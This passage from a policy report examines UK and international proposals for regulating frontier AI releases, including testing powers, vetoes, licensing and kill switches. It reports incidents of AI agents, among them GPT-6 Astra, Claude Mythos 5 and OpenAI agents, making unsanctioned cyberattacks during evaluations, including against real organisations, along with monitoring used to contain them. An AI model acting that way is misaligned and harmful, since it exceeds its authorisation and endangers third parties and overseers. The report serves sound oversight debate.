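Several peers and MPs wanted the bill to do more. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government was resisting, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. AISI has no statutory right of access to models, so it still has to negotiate for it. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the end of November, 10 Downing Street was still offering developers AISI's help with independent evaluation as an optional service.

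In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel separately proposed an emergency power that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs supported the idea but the government did not. The power would have worked only on computers in Britain, and many British users rely on models running abroad. It was also meant for systems that were already dangerous, and would not have made a developer wait before launch.

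By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The following day IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* listed the bill's main effects as tougher security rules for essential services, a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, and higher penalties. Those duties fall mostly on the organisations that attackers target.

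### GPT-6 Astra under these laws

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks in simulations. OpenAI knew of the finding when it released the model, and relied largely on monitoring to contain the behaviour. This makes the case useful for testing what each law adds.

In Europe, OpenAI would have to treat the finding as evidence about two of the risks in the Code, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could still release the model if it judged that monitoring made the remaining risk acceptable, but it would have to explain that judgement to the AI Office. The office could then run its own tests with and without the monitoring. If customers were still at serious risk, the Commission could require a better safeguard or limit who could use the model.

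California's SB 53 was already in force. OpenAI's disclosure of the result in its system card is roughly the kind of openness the law is meant to encourage. To bring a case over the release itself, the attorney general would need to show that OpenAI had departed from its own framework or misled the public about the risk. That would be difficult if the framework treated monitoring as an adequate response. Unlike AISI, an auditor of the kind Illinois will require could investigate who at OpenAI saw the result, when they saw it and why they decided to go ahead.

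In Britain, the clause as Miller describes it would probably not apply to the finding, because every target in AISI's exercise was fake. It might apply if Astra later did the same thing to a real hospital supplier. The government could then require information about how people had lost control of the agent, some of which AISI would have had since before the model's release.

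## Should a government be able to stop a release when a model fails its tests?

British officials have no power to stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in AISI's tests. Two parliamentary committees asked the government to create this power in autumn 2026, but it has not agreed to. The argument is partly about facts, such as how often the tests are wrong, and partly about who should decide how much risk the public takes.

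### Keep testing voluntary

British ministers mostly defend the present system by pointing to existing law. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the "vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. That leaves most of the work to existing regulators. SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government, answering one of the two committees in November, did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or a legal footing for AISI, but said it would keep the rules under review.

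Existing regulators can sometimes get results. The Competition and Markets Authority said that Meta had made the terms of its AI agent, Muse, fairer to British consumers. The data protection regulator has been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer's security incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But these regulators already oversaw unfair terms and personal data, and neither is responsible for deciding whether a model is too good at hacking.

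In Washington the argument is about speed and competition. President Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", WSOC-TV reported. The serious argument for relying on the president is that export controls let him react to a danger legislators did not foresee, as Trump's administration did with Claude Fable 5, without the permanent review that American companies say would help their Chinese rivals.

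Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, though no law required it to. However, the Society for Computers and Law reports that MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

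### Give the institute a right to test

In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried that AISI could not get access to some models before release. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it asked the next government to name the developers that refused and publish their reasons. A legal right of access would go further by requiring developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain, though they would still decide whether to release it.

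The argument against letting testers block a release is that developers will tell them more if they can't punish anyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be an "independent, technical and non-regulatory" body. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch works in a similar way. Its inspectors have the legal power to examine wreckage and demand records, but they can't ground an aircraft. They make recommendations, and the aviation regulator decides what to do about them.

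A right of access would end the uncertainty about which new models AISI receives, but it would not stop a developer that disagrees with AISI's findings from releasing a model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI launched it knowing about the unrequested attacks.

### Create a separate regulator

That kind of disagreement is one reason MPs want a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits.

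The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, four of which concern release. AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. No one is required to check a developer's safety claims independently, and developers don't have to produce a safety assessment before releasing a high-risk system. No regulator can halt a release. These gaps would have to be closed together, because officials can't check claims about a model they can't obtain, and banning it without checking those claims would be arbitrary.

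Under the committee's plan, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Systems would be reassessed after any material change in their abilities, safeguards or use. The regulator could delay or prohibit a release, suspend a running service, and pause high-risk training or testing. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill to create these powers in the next parliamentary session.

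The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took much of its evidence at a hearing on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, concluded that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

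The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. People who resign over safety aren't representative of a company's staff, so their accounts can't show how common these pressures are. The finding that companies use different thresholds is better supported, because anyone can compare the companies' published policies.

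The committee also makes an economic argument. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and says that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of that gain depends on having a regulator.

The committee wants a separate regulator, rather than AISI, to hold the new powers. It says that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff, and it wants to protect both. A separate regulator would also let a developer challenge AISI's evidence before someone who had not produced it. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI the regulator instead. The supporter of Labour's manifesto promise who wrote for LabourList agrees, because AISI already has the expertise. Their plan would avoid having two public bodies compete for the few people who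 can do this work.

The other committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a similar conclusion after considering different harms. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee objects that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, says he wants a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

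A single AI regulator covering every sector could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. But they object that it might not understand how AI is used in, say, health care or legal services. It would also need tests other than AISI's hacking exercises, because a model that posed no cyber danger could still discriminate against job applicants.

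### Require approval first, as for medicines

Both committees' plans would let a model go on sale unless the regulator stepped in, whereas a licensing system would keep it off the market until the regulator approved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argued for approval gates for the most advanced models, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its example. Developers would have to show that their models were safe enough. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* made the same comparison, pointing out that we don't let drug companies decide privately whether they have tested their own medicines enough.

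The history of thalidomide shows why it matters whether a company must prove its product safe or a regulator must prove it dangerous. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the company's evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The FDA still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors linked it to severe birth defects, while British pharmacies had been selling it since 1958.

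Britain's first response was voluntary. The Committee on Safety of Drugs, set up in 1963, had no legal powers, but the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not market a new drug against its advice. Parliament made licensing compulsory in the Medicines Act 1968. A voluntary system can therefore include a veto if companies agree to be bound by it. AI developers have not promised to withhold a model if AISI advises against its release.

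The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug company seeks approval for particular uses and can test the drug on patients who have the disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. An approved drug also stays chemically the same, while developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. Volunteers in a trial can reveal many of a drug's side effects, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. This risk to non-users strengthens the case for government approval, but it also makes the evidence needed for approval harder to collect.

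Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because a trial had found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. A licensed AI model would also need monitoring after release.

### Are the tests good enough for a veto?

Tests can miss dangers and raise false alarms, so a regulator with a veto would sometimes stop safe models and let dangerous ones through. Suppose developers want to release 200 models, of which 10 are too dangerous to release. A test catches 8 of those 10, but it also fails 19 of the 190 safe ones. The regulator would stop 27 models, fewer than a third of them dangerous, and let 2 dangerous ones through.

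If the regulator banned all 27 models permanently, the public would lose 19 safe, useful products. If it held them for a month and ran a second, independent test of the same quality, it would clear about 17 of the 19 safe ones, but it would also wrongly clear one or two of the dangerous ones. Weak tests are therefore a stronger reason to avoid permanent bans than to avoid short delays.

A regulator could also hold back a model because the developer had not supplied enough evidence, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The regulator would not then have to prove the model dangerous, but someone would have to define "enough". At present AISI sets no pass mark, and the first gap listed by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is the absence of agreed harms and risk thresholds. If a veto were introduced before ministers settled these, the regulator would have to invent the standard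 case by case.

### Would developers become less candid?

Companies might be less open with government testers if a failed test could lead to a ban. Even if a court can order a company to hand over a model, it can hardly force engineers to volunteer their concerns. A company that feared a ban might send lawyers instead of engineers to meetings like the weekly ones OpenAI held with AISI's testers in 2025.

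On the other hand, candour has not guaranteed access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, apparently at the US government's request. Some developers also say they want binding rules. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. Amodei's November essay made similar proposals. These proposals don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to accepting a British veto, but it would be awkward for either company to refuse to cooperate with the kind of inspectors it asked for.

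Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would do little to protect developers' candour if AISI had to pass on everything it learned, because anything a developer told AISI would also reach the regulator. The law would have to specify which findings AISI must pass on. A sensible rule might require it to report severe dangers but let it keep early results and tentative concerns between itself and the developer. Bank supervisors do something comparable, since they can punish a bank and still hold regular private talks with its managers.

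### Can one country stop a model?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British veto could therefore make the country less safe from hacking. If Britain blocked a model that was very good at hacking and other countries did not, foreign criminals could still use it against British hospitals, while the hospitals' security teams could not legally use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

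A national block would work better when the harm falls on the model's users. If a chatbot encouraged suicidal people to harm themselves, blocking it in Britain would protect most British users whatever other governments did. The American government is in a stronger position, because it can stop an American developer from releasing a model at all.

Britain's access to foreign models is insecure even without a veto. In July 2026 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited recent American restrictions as evidence that Britain could be cut off "at the whim of its partners" (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). This is a reason to develop AI at home, but it doesn't support a veto, which would give Britain a second way to lose access.

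International coordination is a better answer. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that an emergency "kill switch", which the British government has rejected, could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. The MPs who proposed the new regulator want ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency, including on model access and high-risk releases. They also insist that international talks must not delay safeguards in Britain.

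### Captured or too slow

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of this in AI but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). TechRadar notes that expensive testing rules can help the richest developers, including OpenAI, because smaller rivals can't easily afford to comply.

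The voluntary system is also vulnerable to capture, because AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A regulator with legal powers could at least require access. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the regulator published its decisions and let outsiders challenge them, although keeping tests secret would limit how much it could publish.

Delay may be harder to avoid. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer who favoured a short AI law warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers set out their plans for that Act in 2019, Parliament passed it in 2023, and the main duties on platforms took effect in 2025. A short AI law could avoid some of this delay by creating the powers and letting the regulator update the technical standards.

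Much would depend on what happened when the regulator missed a deadline. If a model could launch automatically after 30 days, an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through. If the model had to wait for an answer, the same regulator could keep a safe product off the market for months without rejecting it. Kelsey worked under the first kind of rule. The company could have sold thalidomide if she had not objected within 60 days, so she kept telling it that its application was incomplete.

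### Is release the right moment?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a veto at launch would have come too late. *Guardrails for growth* accepts this objection, so it calls for the regulator to also have the power to pause training and testing.

Sobel's private member's bill would let the government step in even earlier. It would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system capable of seriously damaging Britain's security, and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to progress far without government support.

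ControlAI also proposes requiring a licence for data centres that can do more than 10^17 calculations per second. At that speed, a data centre would need about 32 years to do the 10^26 calculations that bring a model under California's law. The licence would therefore cover many sites far too small to train a frontier model alone. That would make it harder to split a training run between unlicensed sites, but it would also burden many operators who posed no such risk.

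A British regulator would have trouble applying any of these earlier controls to foreign companies. It can't easily inspect a data centre in Texas, but it can fine a company that sells a model in London. Release may be late to catch a danger, but it may also be when Britain has the most power over a foreign developer.

### AISI's own accident

Government testing can itself put people at risk. In late July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters.

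The technical report, which Willison (2026) quoted, dates the activity to 25–28 July and covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Agents misbehaved in 10 of those attempts (about 8%) and took 19 unsanctioned actions, Cyber Daily reported. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI discovered the agents' activity on 28 July, three days after it started. It opened an investigation within an hour, and stopped the tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the activity reached a severity AISI had not anticipated. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI identified five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

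On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and "the work that remains", so by its own account it had not finished making its tests secure. If testers gain a legal right to access more models, or versions with fewer safeguards, they should therefore take on duties too. These could include isolating the model by default, monitoring it in real time and reporting accidents to someone outside the institute.

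AISI allowed internet access to find out what the models could do, and a fully isolated test might miss abilities that matter in real use. One compromise would be to open only the connections a test needs and have someone ready to cut them.

Sharing models with more testers also makes an accident more likely. If five organisations each had a 2% chance of a serious escape in a year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Bringing several approved teams to one secure site would probably be safer than sending each of them a copy of the model.

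The accident is an argument against making AISI the regulator, because AISI would then be responsible for investigating itself. It is a weaker argument for leaving tests to developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents. A separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk testing could pause AISI's tests too, if Parliament wrote the law to cover public bodies.

### Evidence that could change minds

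Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, though people would still disagree about how much delay a given danger justifies.

| Disputed fact | Evidence that would help decide it | How it would affect the argument |
|---|---|---|
| How often do tests give the wrong answer? | Blind trials on models with known dangers, and predictions recorded before release and compared with later incidents | Low error rates would strengthen the case for a veto or licensing, and high ones the case for access alone |
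| Do developers fix severe findings voluntarily? | A complete count of findings, repairs and retests | A high repair rate before release would support the voluntary system |
| Does compulsion reduce candour? | A comparison of what the same companies tell AISI and the EU's AI Office | A clear drop would favour keeping AISI out of enforcement |
| Can one country protect itself by stopping a release? | Attacks and defenders' losses in countries that get a model at different times | If delay brought no benefit, a national veto would be hard to justify for that risk |
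| How much harm begins before release? | Mandatory incident reports that record whether a model was in training, testing, internal use or public use | A large share would favour earlier controls over a veto at launch |

The comparison with the EU could begin first, because the Commission already has its powers and several developers deal with both it and AISI. It would have to allow for the possibility that a company is open with AISI partly to avoid a British version of the European law.
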